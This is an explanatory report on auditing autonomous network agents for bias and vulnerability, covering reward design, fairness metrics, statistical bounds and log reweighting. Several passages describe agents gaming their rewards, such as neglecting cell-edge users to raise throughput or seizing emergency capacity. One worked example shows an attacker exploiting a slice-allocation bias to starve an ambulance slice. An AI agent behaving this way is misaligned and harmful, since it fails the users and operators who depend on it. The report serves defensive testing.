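# Detecting Hidden Biases and Vulnerabilities in Autonomous Network Agents

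## What network agents decide, and what bias and vulnerability mean

A network agent is software that observes a communication network, chooses an action and carries it out with little or no human approval. Telephone companies and other network operators use or plan to use these agents for work that engineers once did by hand, such as steering traffic, allocating radio capacity, repairing configurations and containing intrusions.

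There are two main types of network agent. A learned controller makes decisions with a neural network that engineers have trained for one control task, usually by reinforcement learning, in which the software tries actions and adjusts itself to increase a number called the reward. A language-model agent uses a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, to read data, reason in text and call tools that query or change the network. In both types, the policy is the rule that determines what the agent does based on what it observes. The agent mostly observes telemetry, which is the logs, measurements and traces that a network produces about itself.

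Either type of agent may have a bias, meaning that it repeatedly makes the same mistake in the same direction. It may also have a vulnerability, a weakness that lets an attacker or an unusual but possible condition push it into a harmful decision. Operators can miss both for a long time, because the average over the whole network can look healthy while one group of users gets poor service.

### Four decisions

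A server sending a film to a phone can't directly see how much capacity the path has. A learned controller infers it from how long acknowledgements take to return and how many packets are lost. The controller can change only the sending rate, about once per round trip, which is every few tens of milliseconds on many internet paths. If the rate is too low, the viewer gets a worse picture, and if it is too high, a queue builds up at the narrowest link and everyone else on that link waits or loses packets. The sender's own measurements capture this harm to others poorly or not at all.

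Agents that divide radio capacity make decisions slightly less often. Mobile operators sell slices, which are shares of the network's resources reserved for one service or customer. A base station hands out its capacity in small units of time and frequency called resource blocks. The agent reads how much data each slice has waiting, how long it has waited and how good the radio signal is. It then changes how many blocks each slice gets, anywhere from many times a second to once every few seconds. An error affects whoever uses the slice that got too few blocks, such as someone playing a game or a paramedic sending video from an ambulance.

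Changing a router's configuration is more often a job for a language-model agent. The agent reads configuration files, routing tables, alarms and trouble tickets, and it can issue commands that prefer one route over another, remove a filter or shut a port. It takes seconds to minutes, mostly to read and reason. One wrong line can cut off a region, and sometimes also the connection an engineer would need to undo the change.

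The fourth decision is whether to isolate a host (a computer on the network) that an intruder may control. A security agent reads alerts, login records and the pattern of connections between machines, and within seconds or minutes it can block the host or move it to a quarantined part of the network. The two possible errors hurt different people. Wrongly isolating a hospital server stops the hospital's work, while leaving a compromised server connected exposes every machine it can reach.

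TM Forum's *The AI did not “go rogue”*, an opinion piece from the telecom industry's association, argues that how much an operator should let an agent do depends on how far an error spreads and whether anyone can reverse it. It adds that a person cannot meaningfully supervise thousands of decisions at machine speed. An operator therefore can't realistically have someone review each action an agent takes on the sending rate or the slices, and has to find the faults beforehand or catch them with other software.

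### The control loop

All four agents run the same loop of observing, deciding and acting. *Assured AI-Native Network Control Loops* (Belter and Głąbowski, 2026) traces this loop to MAPE-K, a template from research on self-managing computers. The name stands for monitor, analyse, plan and execute over a shared store of knowledge. At time *t*, the agent receives an observation *o*(*t*), and its policy π picks the action *a*(*t*) = π(*o*(*t*)). The network then moves to a new state, which depends on that action and on what users and equipment do in the meantime. The next observation, *o*(*t*+1), comes from this new state.

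So the agent's later data are partly its own doing. Suppose a slice needs 50 resource blocks and the agent gives it 30. The slice can carry only 30 blocks' worth of traffic, and 30 is what goes into the log, because

logged traffic = min(demand, capacity granted).

Retraining the agent on that log will teach it that the slice needs 30. Users may also give up and go elsewhere, and then demand really does fall. Similarly, in security, the suspicious traffic stops once the agent has isolated a host, which looks like success whether or not there was an intruder. An operator can avoid these errors only with ground truth, a record of what really happened that is kept independently of the agent's reward and observations.

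### Where the agents run, and how much they decide

In mobile networks, many of the agents that researchers study run in Open RAN, a radio access network (the base stations and the equipment that controls them) with open interfaces that let an operator install separate control applications. Belter and Głąbowski describe an architecture with two controllers. The near-real-time controller hosts applications called xApps, which act within about a second and might adjust slice shares or move phones between cells. The non-real-time controller hosts slower applications called rApps and handles longer-term optimisation, policies and the management of the AI models. An rApp might decide each hour which cells should save energy, and an xApp then works within that policy. xApps from different suppliers can act on the same cells with different goals, and Belter and Głąbowski note that their actions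 can conflict directly, or indirectly through a shared performance measure. The network's openness also gives attackers more places to attack.

The industry uses a scale from 0 to 5 to describe how much such software decides. TM Forum's *Level 4 industry blueprint* (2024) scores five tasks: awareness of what is happening, analysis, decision, execution, and intent (setting the goal). At Level 0 people do all five, with some help in monitoring. At Level 1 the system carries out specific, repetitive subtasks that people have configured in advance. At Level 2 it executes by itself and runs closed loops for particular units under fixed rules, but people still decide. At Level 3 it senses changes and adjusts itself in certain parts of the network, and shares the analysis and decisions with people. At Level 4 it handles everything from awareness to execution, and people share only in setting goals.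 At Level 5 it does all five tasks in all scenarios. A Level 4 rating covers one operation in one part of the network, such as fault management in the radio network. The rating is based on who does the work, so a biased agent can still earn it.

### How far operators have gone by late 2026

Operators let agents make some decisions on their own, most of them narrow. Deutsche Telekom's RAN Guardian, a language-model system built on Google's Gemini, has been live in Germany since November 2025. One of its agents scans online directories and social media for upcoming public events, a second checks whether nearby antennas can handle the load, and a third reallocates resources or adjusts configurations. In the company's own announcement, *Deutsche Telekom and Google Cloud Collaborate for Superior Network Experience*, Geelen reports that the system triggered more than 100 corrective actions by itself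 at Christmas markets in its first month. During the Carnival season of February 2026, it covered about 130 events served by 611 mobile sites and adjusted the five sites that reached peak load. These figures cover actions and time saved but not mistakes, and five interventions would be too few to estimate an error rate anyway.

Other operators have given agents similar autonomy in other parts of the network. Telefónica's agents forecast capacity shortages and automatically adjust routing policies or assign more computing resources, according to PYMNTS's *More Than Half of Telecoms Run AI Agents in Production*. In Australia, NBN Co and Ericsson obtained a Level 4 validation in June 2026 for handling one problem, a weather condition that bends radio signals and degrades fixed wireless service. The agent predicts the degradation, finds the cause and applies a fix, with automatic rollback and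 no human intervention in what Ericsson calls the standard operational flow. Telecoms Tech News (2026), which describes the case, rightly tells readers to ask what falls outside that flow and who is on duty when it happens. Malaysia's DNB has since added a validation for handling faults in its radio network, according to Tanner's *DNB and Ericsson expand Level 4 autonomy to RAN fault management*.

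The number of validations is growing quickly. TM Forum had reported 40 across 17 operators by June 2026, and it awarded more than 35 at its Bangkok event in November, according to TeleSemana's *TM Forum otorga más de 35 validaciones de redes autónomas* (2026). Ratings of whole networks have risen more slowly. In a TM Forum survey of 125 people at 80 companies, 21% put their company at Level 3 or above overall, up from 19% a year earlier. Fierce Network's *Telcos pick up the pace to Level 4 autonomous networks* compares this with a study by the consultancy Accenture, which placed 79% of operators at Level 0 or 1. It is hard to say which is more accurate, since TM Forum itself found its scoring tool too subjective.

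People also remain in the loop in most places. PYMNTS's *AT&T Turns to Autonomous AI Agents to Slash Fraud* describes AT&T's network agents as finding the causes of alerts and proposing code patches, with a human engineer still involved. The research firm TeckNexus, which tracks 50 operators, found none that had removed human reviewers from exception handling. In *Autonomous networks are one thing*, Pearce (2026) still described agents in November as analysing data, finding faults and recommending actions, with independent action as the longer-term ambition. This evidence points to a few live closed loops and many more agents whose advice a person can still refuse. An agent that only advises can also be biased, and an engineer who routinely accepts its advice will pass the bias on.

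### Four sources of bias

An agent can be wrong without being biased. If a controller gives a slice five blocks too many in one minute and five too few in the next, it is imprecise, but its errors average out to zero. If it gives rural cells five blocks too few in every busy hour, its average error for those cells in those hours is minus five blocks, and more data of the same kind will not reduce it.

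Unrepresentative data are the most familiar source of bias. *A Tutorial on Cognitive Biases in Agentic AI-Driven 6G Autonomous Networks* (Chergui, Rezazadeh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a language model trained on data from a region with one kind of infrastructure. In a region with newer equipment, the model may keep favouring the older design and manage the newer equipment badly. A learned controller has the same problem if its training traffic came only from cities or only from weekdays.

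A badly chosen reward can produce bias even from perfect data. Suppose an operator rewards a controller for the total traffic that a cell carries. A resource block carries more data to a phone near the mast than to one at the edge of the cell, so the controller raises its reward by serving the near phones first, and people at the edge consistently get worse service. Chergui and colleagues connect this to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In a language-model agent, the instruction serves as the reward, and "maximize throughput at all costs" can lead to the same result. TM Forum's opinion piece gives the hypothetical example of an agent that is told to reduce congestion as fast as possible and takes capacity that an emergency service needs. In cyber defence, a reward that counts only stopped intrusions will train an agent to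 isolate too many hosts.

The third source is distorted reasoning, mainly in language models. Chergui and colleagues borrow their terms for it from the psychology of human judgement. In one hypothetical case, an agent that divides bandwidth favours the slice with the most recent or most frequent requests and neglects others in need. In another, a security agent looks only for evidence of the threat it already suspects and overlooks a new kind of attack. The first number in a prompt can also sway a decision (anchoring), as can the wording of a question (framing). The psychological terms are best taken loosely, because an operator can measure a pattern in an agent's decisions without knowing what goes on inside the model.

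Lastly, a system may treat groups of users or places unequally because of whom it measures, whose complaints count or what threshold triggers help. For example, RAN Guardian might have more trouble finding a gathering of people who post little online, or who post where the agent does not look, than a festival of the same size with thousands of posts. This is an inference from the design, not a reported fault. Such gaps are easy to overlook in network-wide figures. If 50 out of 1,000 equally busy cells lose a fifth of their traffic, the network's total traffic falls by only 1%.

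### How an attacker can use a bias

Bias can do harm in normal operation, without an attacker. The rural cells in the example above are underserved even on an ordinary day. A vulnerability may do no harm for years, until an attacker finds it or a storm disables half the masts and puts the agent in a situation unlike anything in its training. Some vulnerabilities, such as a tool that accepts commands from anyone, involve no bias. But a bias can help an attacker, who can learn the consistent, predictable error and plan around it.

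As an example with invented numbers, the agent that favours whichever slice has sent the most requests recently might divide 100 resource blocks in proportion to each slice's requests in the last second. Slice A serves ordinary customers, and slice B serves an ambulance service that needs 40 blocks. Each normally sends 50 requests a second and gets 50 blocks, so nobody notices a problem. An attacker with a few ordinary phones in slice A then adds 150 small requests a second. Slice A now sends 200 of the 250 requests and gets 80 blocks, which leaves slice B with 20, half of what it needs.

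The attacker has not broken into anything and every request is real, so a search for falsified telemetry would find nothing. Limiting how many requests a phone may send would help for a while, but the lasting fix is to remove the bias by making the agent weigh need rather than the number of requests.

### The checks, in order

*TM Forum calls for controls on telecoms AI agents* (Daws, 2026) reports that in September 2026 TM Forum urged operators to limit their agents' authority and verify their actions. The order of the checks matters because an operator who has not defined a bad decision will not recognise one in a test, and a flaw in the data costs less to repair before release than after an outage.

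1. Define a bad decision, including who bears the harm, and arrange an independent record of ground truth.
2. Check the training data for gaps, and check whether the agent has learned a shortcut, meaning a feature that predicts the right answer in those data by accident.
3. Run the agent in an emulated network, on faults whose causes the testers know.
4. Give a language-model agent pairs of inputs that differ only in something irrelevant, and compare its decisions.
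5. Attack the agent, for instance with falsified telemetry.
6. Prove mathematically, where the policy is simple enough, that it stays within set limits.
7. Test it together with the other agents on the network, then release it in stages, with rules for which actions need a person's approval.
8. Monitor the live agent, and keep a simpler fallback controller ready to take over.

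## Defining and measuring a bad decision

Before testing an agent, an operator must write down what counts as a bad decision. A usable definition states the harmful event, who is harmed, how long it must last and which record will show it. For an agent that divides radio capacity, one definition might be: data in the ambulance slice waits more than 200 milliseconds, as timed by test phones in the ambulances, while another slice holds unused resource blocks. The same definition can later supply an alarm threshold for the live agent. Writing these definitions takes work, and a learned controller already has a reward, which looks like a measure of quality.

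The reward can't be the test, though. Training pushes the reward up, so a high reward shows only that the training worked. A controller that earns its reward by neglecting the edge of the cell will score very well. The reward also usually comes from the same kind of measurements that the agent receives, so an event missing from those measurements will also be missing from the reward.

### Five rewards and one independent score

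In *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence*, Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis (2026) measured how far a reward can depart from what happens in the network. They trained agents to defend two simulated networks against an intruder. The simpler simulator, Yawning Titan, has 2 to 50 hosts in a line. The intruder enters at a fixed host and attacks in 90% of time steps, and its attacks never fail. The agent can scan the network, restore a host to a clean state or, in the extended version, place a decoy. The other simulator, MiniCAGE, models a 13-host company network divided into user machines, enterprise servers and an operational section that contains the intruder's target. In MiniCAGE, the agent has 145 possible actions, while the intruder knows part of the layout in advance and takes the shortest route.

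The researchers compared three sparse rewards, which give the agent feedback only in a few situations, with two dense ones, which give it at nearly every step. In Yawning Titan they work as follows:

- Sparse positive: +1 for each step that ends with no host in the intruder's hands.
- Sparse negative: −1 when the intruder holds every host.
- Sparse positive-negative: both of these.
- Dense negative: −1 for each compromised host.
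- Complex dense negative: −1 for each compromised host, plus charges for actions, such as 0.5 for restoring a host and 0.25 for placing a decoy.

The last of these resembles the rewards that come with most such simulators. For MiniCAGE, the researchers replaced it with the simulator's own default reward, left out the simple dense reward and adapted the sparse ones. Under the sparse rewards, the agent earned a point only if the intruder had not got past the user machines, and lost a point when the intruder disrupted the operational server.

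The researchers trained 25 agents from scratch for each setting, then ran the trained agents through 1,000 episodes of 100 steps. Repeating the training matters because reinforcement learning involves a lot of chance, so two agents with the same reward can behave differently.

Both simulators move in turns. In the standard order the intruder attacks, the agent responds, and only then does the simulator calculate the reward. Suppose the intruder holds two hosts and takes a third, and the agent restores the third within the same step. The count at the end of the step is two, and the third compromise leaves no trace in the reward or in the agent's next observation. On a real network, an intruder might need only that moment to copy a password file. Bates and colleagues therefore read the simulator's internal state and gave each step *t* a ground-truth score:

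score(*t*) = max(hosts compromised during the step, hosts compromised at its end).

In the example this is max(3, 2) = 3, and lower scores are better.

An operator who compares only rewards can mistake the better-protected network for the worse one, because a higher reward can accompany a worse ground-truth score. When the intruder moved first, agents trained on the sparse positive reward earned a perfect 100 points per episode, although the intruder briefly held a host in nine steps out of ten. When the agent moved first and could place decoys, its average reward fell to 93.5, but the average number of compromised hosts also fell, from 0.9 to about 0.3.

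The ground-truth score also puts all five rewards on one scale. The figures below show the average number of compromised hosts per step. The Yawning Titan figures come from the version with decoys and cover all network sizes and orders of moves.

| Reward used in training | Yawning Titan, mean | Yawning Titan, worst 5% | MiniCAGE, mean | MiniCAGE, worst 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse positive | 2.69 | 2.87 | 1.29 | 3.11 |
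| Sparse positive-negative | 2.00 | 2.16 | 1.35 | 2.93 |
| Sparse negative | 10.29 | 10.90 | 2.77 | 3.64 |
| Dense negative | 6.29 | 6.60 | not tested | not tested |
| Complex dense negative (in MiniCAGE, the default) | 6.21 | 6.52 | 1.41 | 2.02 |

In Yawning Titan, agents trained on the two sparse rewards that include a positive point did far better than agents trained on dense rewards. In the 50-host network with the intruder moving first, all 25 agents trained on each of these two rewards found the best possible defence, and none of the agents trained on dense rewards did. The sparse negative reward failed because an agent that learns to avoid total defeat stops receiving any feedback.

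The order of moves affected the results as much as the reward did. When the first mover was chosen at random, so that the intruder could sometimes act twice in a row, the average for the sparse positive-negative agents in the 50-host network rose from 0.9 compromised hosts to 18. The average for the agents with either dense reward was above 30. In a test with a fixed order, some of these agents would have looked nearly perfect because the intruder had to take turns, which real intruders don't do.

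Bates and colleagues recommend sparse rewards as the default for cyber defence, with reservations. Sparse rewards work here partly because every episode starts with a clean or nearly clean network, so the agent earns the reward often enough to learn. Both simulators are also much simpler than a real network. The ground-truth score requires access to the simulator's internal state, which no one has on a live network. An operator can therefore use the score in testing but will need some other independent record after release.

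### The average of the worst cases

In the MiniCAGE columns of the table, the sparse positive agents had the best mean, 1.29 compromised hosts against 1.41 for the default reward, but in the worst 5% of cases they lost 3.11 hosts against 2.02. A simpler example shows how this can happen. Policy A loses one host in each of 100 episodes, while policy B loses none in 95 episodes and 15 in each of the other five. B has the better mean, 0.75 hosts per episode against 1, but over its worst five episodes it loses an average of 15 hosts, compared with one for A.

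This average over the worst cases is the conditional value at risk, or CVaR, a measure that comes from finance. For a loss *X* and a chosen share of worst cases, such as 5%, find the threshold *v* that separates the worst 5% of outcomes from the rest. Then

CVaR = the average of *X* over the outcomes beyond *v*.

The result depends on the share of worst episodes being averaged, so the operator should choose that share before seeing any results. Over the worst 10% of episodes, B's average falls to 7.5, because it now includes five episodes without losses as well as the five bad ones. B still looks worse than A for any share below 75%. A small share also needs a lot of data. The worst 5% of 100 episodes is only five, so one more or one fewer disaster would change the average a great deal.

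In MiniCAGE, the bad cases came from the operational server, which the intruder disrupted 0.28 times per episode against the sparse positive agents and 0.03 times against agents with the default reward. But the sparse positive agents kept the intruder mostly on user machines. It gained privileged access to enterprise servers 1.3 times per episode against them, compared with 21.8 times against the default-reward agents. Bates and colleagues attribute part of this difference to the penalties in the default reward. It deducts 1 point for restoring a host, the same as for leaving an enterprise server compromised for one step or a user machine for ten. The agents trained with it spent most of their restorations on enterprise servers and neglected the user machines, where the intruder gets in.

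Bates and colleagues suspect that more tuning would fix the sparse agents' bad cases, and they consider it untenable to sacrifice enterprise servers to protect the operational one. An operator whose operational server runs a power station might accept that sacrifice. The ground-truth score counts every host equally, which makes it independent of the reward, but equal weighting is still a judgement about harm. An operator can weight the hosts differently, as long as it discloses the weights before the test.

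Language-model agents can neglect rare bad cases too. *LLM-Based Agentic Negotiation for 6G* (Chergui, Rezazadeh and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which two such agents bargained over radio bandwidth and computing power. One represented a slice for ordinary broadband and the other a slice with a strict limit on delay, such as 10 milliseconds. Each could test a proposal on a digital twin, a software copy of the network, which returned a range of possible delays. Agents that looked only at the average delay broke the strict limit in 11 of 200 trials. Agents that used CVaR never broke it, though they saved less energy. The CVaR agents also aimed for 80% of the permitted delay and added a further margin when the twin's predictions varied widely, so the improvement can't be attributed to CVaR alone.

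### What Jain's index leaves out

Average losses, even over the worst cases, don't show whether the same people lose every time. Network engineers most often measure equality with an index that Jain, Chiu and Hawe proposed in 1984. If *n* users receive the amounts *x*₁ to *x*ₙ, then

J = (*x*₁ + … + *x*ₙ)² / (*n* × (*x*₁² + … + *x*ₙ²)).

J is 1 when everyone receives the same amount and 1/*n* when one user gets everything.

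For example, a network might have 90 urban cells that get 10 Mbit/s each and 10 rural cells that get 4 Mbit/s each. The sum is 940 and the sum of the squares is 9,160, so Jain's index is J = 940² / (100 × 9,160) = 0.96. This is close to 1, the value for perfect equality, even though each rural cell gets less than half as much as each urban cell. If the agent cut off the rural cells completely, J would still be 0.90. The index measures inequality across all cells, so a small group has little effect on it, however badly that group fares.

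To compare two groups, the operator calculates the average for each and reports the ratio, here 10/4 = 2.5, or the difference, 6 Mbit/s. For more than two groups, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends calculating the share of users in each class who get the service their contract promises, and reporting all the shares along with the lowest. A change to the agent then counts as improving fairness only if the lowest share rises.

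*FairShare* (Hashemi Natanzi, Mohammadi and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern in a simulation of satellite internet for 1,000 users in and around New York. All the policies tested scored above 0.95 on Jain's index, but under a conventional scheduler that serves the users with the best signal first, urban users got a share of the spectrum 1.84 times as often as rural users. About two-thirds of users received nothing at any given moment, so an index over all users at that moment would be 0.35 at most, and the high scores must describe only served users or averages over time.

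The ratio of 1.84 is the average of 20 snapshots taken over ten minutes. The ratio ranged from about 0.9 to 3.9 as the satellites moved, so an auditor who looked at a single moment could have reported almost any value in that range. Dividing the average urban rate (39.3%) by the average rural rate (25.7%) gives only 1.53. Either calculation is defensible, but the operator should choose one in advance. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for 6G AI-RAN* (2026) points out that a scheduler can divide one time slot unequally and still be fair over a longer period. The right period to measure depends on the harm, since a surgeon steering a robot will notice a bad half-second that a video viewer with a few seconds in the buffer won't.

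### Harm to the people already there

Ware, Mukerjee and colleagues (2019) object to the index on other grounds in *Beyond Jain's Fairness Index*. They asked when a company may introduce a new method of controlling sending rates on an internet that other people already use. Suppose one sender using the new method and one using an old method share a 100 Mbit/s link. J is 0.61 whether the new method gets 90 Mbit/s and the old one 10, or the reverse, but only the first case gives existing users a reason to complain. Ware and colleagues add that even established methods don't achieve equal shares, and that the usual fairness measures deal only with throughput, while a video call may suffer more from delay.

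They propose measuring harm instead. If a connection gets throughput *x* when alone and *y* once a new connection joins, the harm is (*x* − *y*)/*x*. A video call that drops from 15 to 10 Mbit/s when a flatmate starts a large download has a harm of 0.33. For delay, where less is better, the formula becomes (*y* − *x*)/*y*, so a rise from 40 to 50 milliseconds is a harm of 0.2. A new method is acceptable if it harms existing connections no more than they already harm one another.

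Some loss is unavoidable when more people share a link. *Improving Evaluation of Heterogeneous Congestion Control Algorithm Interactions* (Ware, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore calculates relative harm by subtracting the harm that equal sharing would cause from the measured harm. In two of its tests, one connection using Cubic, the standard method in Linux, competed with three using Google's BBR. Equal sharing would have left Cubic with 25% of what it got alone, but it kept about 5% in the first test and about 45% in the second. J was 0.8 in both tests, while relative harm was 0.2 in the first and −0.2 in the second, so only relative harm shows whether Cubic got less or more than an equal share.

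An operator who replaces an old controller with a learned one can use the same idea and compare each group's service before and after. This measures harm relative to the old controller, so if the old controller underserved rural cells and the new one underserves them just as badly, the measured harm is zero. The operator therefore also needs to compare service between groups.

### Unequal treatment by learned controllers

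There is still little direct evidence on learned radio controllers, and most of it is reported as Jain's fairness index. In the Open RAN scenarios of *Optimisation of Resource Allocation in Heterogeneous Wireless Networks Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a learned allocator scored about 0.65 to 0.75. A greedy scheduler that maximised total traffic scored below 0.25 and starved phones at the edge of the cell. The learned allocator was fairer than this weak baseline but still left considerable inequality.

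*Intelligent resource allocation in wireless networks via deep reinforcement learning* (2026) compares a learned power controller with a simple baseline that gives every user the same fixed power. With three users, fixed power scored 0.910 and the learned controller averaged 0.738. The learned controller's score also varied widely between training runs, with a spread of 0.194 compared with 0.002 for fixed power. One trained copy may treat its users almost equally while another with the same code and reward does not, so an operator has to test the copy it will release and test again after every retraining. A neural bandit, another learning method, scored 0.920 on the same task, so learning does not always produce inequality.

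The reward in that study had no term for fairness, but adding one does not always help. *Fair-Aurora* (2026) added a penalty for unfairness to the reward of Aurora, a learned controller of sending rates, and found settings in which a larger penalty made the sharing less fair.

*ALLSTaR* (2025) describes a related problem in schedulers whose code a language model wrote from published designs. One scheduler was supposed to favour phones at the edge of the cell, but it gave fewer resources to one such phone. It identified edge phones by their low average data rate, which depends on the scheduler's own earlier decisions. The researchers suspect a feedback loop and suggest using signal quality instead. An auditor can make the same mistake by comparing "fast phones" with "slow phones", because the agent's decisions determine which phones are in each group. It is better to group phones by location,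 or by signal quality measured independently of the agent.

### Which differences to adjust for

Suppose a comparison finds that rural cells get fewer resource blocks than urban ones. The agent's supplier may reply that rural cells are less busy, have weaker signals or serve customers on cheaper contracts. To check whether one of these differences explains the gap, an analyst adjusts for it by comparing only rural and urban cells that are alike in that respect. This adjustment can remove a false alarm or hide a real bias.

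*Omitted and Included Variable Bias in Tests for Disparate Impact* (Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues, 2018) explains both errors with cases from American law. If a bank considers payment history and the analyst leaves it out, the comparison may show discrimination where there is none. The opposite error is to adjust for too much. An electricity company required a high-school diploma for promotion, which excluded many black employees and had little to do with the job. An analyst who compared only employees with the same education would have found a smaller racial gap in promotions, because the diploma rule caused the gap. Jung and colleagues adjust only for an estimate of what the decision should depend on. For 2.2 million police stops in New York, this method found substantially larger racial gaps in who was searched than the usual adjustment for every recorded detail.

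For an agent that divides radio capacity, the decision should depend mostly on need, and load is the most natural measure of need. Ignoring load can cause large errors. *From Confounding to Counterfactuals* (Elhamirad, Thomas and Tajer, 2026) reports simulations in which a cell's load affected both how the scheduler allocated blocks of capacity and how well phones performed. A simple estimate overstated the effect of giving a phone all the blocks by 73.3%, and adjusting for load reduced the error to 9.8%.

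The analyst must measure load by actual demand, however, because logged traffic can't exceed what the agent granted. An analyst who adjusts for logged traffic will match a rural cell that needed 50 blocks and got 30 with an urban cell that needed only 30 and got them all, and will wrongly conclude that there is no bias. Independent estimates of demand, such as those based on queued data or periods with spare capacity, avoid part of this problem but miss customers who have given up.

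The analyst has to adjust for radio quality to find out whether the agent treats two phones with the same signal differently because of where they are, but must not adjust for it to find out whether people in the countryside get usable service, because weak signals are one of the reasons they don't. In the simulation by Hashemi Natanzi and colleagues, rural signals were typically 5 to 10 decibels weaker, partly because the satellites aimed their beams at cities. The scheduler used only the signal, so comparing users with equal signals would have shown almost no gap, which describes the scheduler's rule correctly but its effect poorly.

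Contracts seem the easiest case, because a customer who pays for a guaranteed rate should get more, and the operator can check each customer's service against the contract. But if the operator sells the better contract only in cities, adjusting for the contract hides a difference that the operator created. The safest practice is to publish the unadjusted gap first, then the adjusted one, with a reason for each adjustment.

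### How many trials a claim needs

Once the operator has defined a bad decision, they can count how often the agent makes one. A count of zero is the hardest result to interpret. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering et al., 1995) gives surgeons a simple rule: after *n* operations without a certain complication, its risk could still be as high as 3/*n*.

The rule follows from a short calculation. If the agent fails with probability *p* in each trial and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failure in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The largest *p* that is still compatible with a clean record, at 95% confidence, is the one for which this chance is 5%:

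(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*.

The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded up from 2.996. When there are few trials, the exact formula gives a slightly lower figure than the rule. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robotics, gives 13.9% after 20 clean trials and 5.8% after 50.

To claim a failure rate below 1 in 10,000, an operator therefore needs about 30,000 clean trials, which take three weeks at one minute per trial on a single simulator. Even at that failure rate, an agent that makes a decision every second would make more than eight bad ones a day. For the CVaR agents that stayed within the delay limit in all 200 trials, the same rule shows only that the failure rate is probably below 1.5%. Testing becomes impractical for failures much rarer than 1 in 10,000, and a mathematical proof may be better if the policy is simple enough.

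Each failure increases the number of episodes needed to certify a low failure rate. *CORE-RL* (2026) calculates that certifying a failure rate below 5% for a reinforcement-learning policy, at the lower confidence level of 90%, takes 45 episodes if none fails, 77 if one does and 105 if two do. Testers should choose the number of episodes beforehand, because these figures don't hold if they keep testing until the result looks good.

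The rule applies to each group separately. If only 3,000 of the 30,000 trials involve rural cells and none of them fails, the upper bound on the rural failure rate is 1 in 1,000, ten times the bound for the whole network. An operator who cares about a small group has to give it a larger share of the trials than its share of the network.

All of this assumes independent trials, and tests of network agents rarely are. Testers tend to take a few network layouts and traffic recordings and run each many times with small changes. If the agent handles one layout well, it will probably handle the next variation of it well too, so each further run adds less information than a fresh situation would. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) gives the standard correction. With *m* trials per layout and a correlation ρ between them, the effective number of trials is

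*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ).

With 25 trials per layout and a correlation of only 0.1, the divisor is 3.4. The 30,000 trials are then equivalent to about 8,800 independent trials, and the bound rises from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 2,900.

Stronger correlation between trials raises the upper limit on an event's rate far more. In one experiment in *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (2026), an event occurred in none of 141 trials. If the trials had been independent, the upper limit on its rate would have been 2.7%. But they came from only a dozen configurations, and with complete correlation within each one the limit was 41.7%. An operator therefore strengthens its claim more by testing new layouts, faults and traffic patterns than by repeating the ones it already has.

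Even 30,000 independent trials bound the failure rate only for the kinds of situation the testers sampled. If they sampled ordinary weekdays, the bound may not hold during a flood or a football final. It also doesn't hold against an adaptive attacker, who will look for the one situation in 10,000 in which the agent fails and then bring it about.

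## Checking the data and what the agent learned from it

An operator usually has months of logs from the controller that a new agent would replace, and the easiest test is to replay them. In this method, which networking researchers call trace-driven simulation, the tester takes a recorded trace, such as a connection's speed each second, and calculates how the new agent would have performed under it. This puts no customers at risk, but the resulting ranking of agents can be wrong because the old controller's choices affected the trace.

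*Biases in data-driven networking, and what to do about them* (Bartulovic, Jiang and colleagues, 2017) describes two pitfalls in using network data. The policies in place when the operator collected the data skew it, and some groups of users appear too rarely to support an estimate.

### A log that ranks two paths wrongly

Suppose an operator can send traffic over path A or path B, and B is faster at every hour. Suppose also that the old controller mostly used A when the network was quiet and B when it was busy.

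| | Delay in quiet hours | Delay in busy hours | Average in the log | Average after reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path A | 18 ms (900 flows) | 45 ms (100 flows) | 20.7 ms | 31.5 ms |
| Path B | 15 ms (100 flows) | 38 ms (900 flows) | 35.7 ms | 26.5 ms |

The log average for A is 0.9 × 18 + 0.1 × 45 = 20.7 ms, and for B it is 0.1 × 15 + 0.9 × 38 = 35.7 ms. B's average is higher only because the old controller used B mostly during busy hours. An agent that learned from these averages would send everything over A, the slower path.

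Reweighting corrects this. The analyst divides each flow's contribution by the probability that the old controller would have picked that path at that hour. In quiet hours it picked A for 900 of 1,000 flows, a probability of 0.9, so each of those flows counts 1/0.9 = 1.11 times. In busy hours it picked A with probability 0.1, so each flow on A counts ten times. The 900 quiet flows and the 100 busy ones now count as 1,000 each, and A's average is (18 + 45)/2 = 31.5 ms. The same calculation gives 26.5 ms for B, which correctly puts B's average below A's. The two groups should count equally because half of all the flows in the log fell in quiet hours.

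The method fails if the log doesn't record what the old controller was reacting to. Without the hour, or some other sign of load, the analyst can't calculate the probabilities. *Pitfalls of data-driven networking* (Sruthi, Rao and Ribeiro, 2020) describes such hidden causes in video streaming logs, where network conditions influence both the player's choices and the results.

Reweighting also fails if the old controller never took the action in question. If it had sent no busy-hour flows over A, there would be nothing to reweight, and many controllers follow fixed rules that leave such gaps. Rare actions are nearly as bad. In the example, 100 of the 1,000 flows over A carry half the weight, so A's average is only about as precise as an average of 360 equally weighted flows. Long sequences of decisions make this much worse because the probabilities multiply. If the old controller would have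 agreed with the new agent on each decision half the time, only about one in a million recorded sequences of 20 decisions will match the new agent's choices throughout.

Finally, reweighting can't show how the network would respond to the new agent. If the agent moves all busy-hour traffic to B, B will carry more than it did in the log and may no longer take 38 ms.

The shortage of data on small groups needs its own check. If 5% of the flows come from rural customers, the 100 busy-hour flows on A include about five of theirs. Before calculating anything, an analyst should count the cases in the log for each combination of group, condition and action. If the count is close to zero, the operator can collect more data, for instance by letting the old controller choose at random for a small share of traffic, or accept that the log can't support a claim about that group.

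### Simulating what the trace would have been

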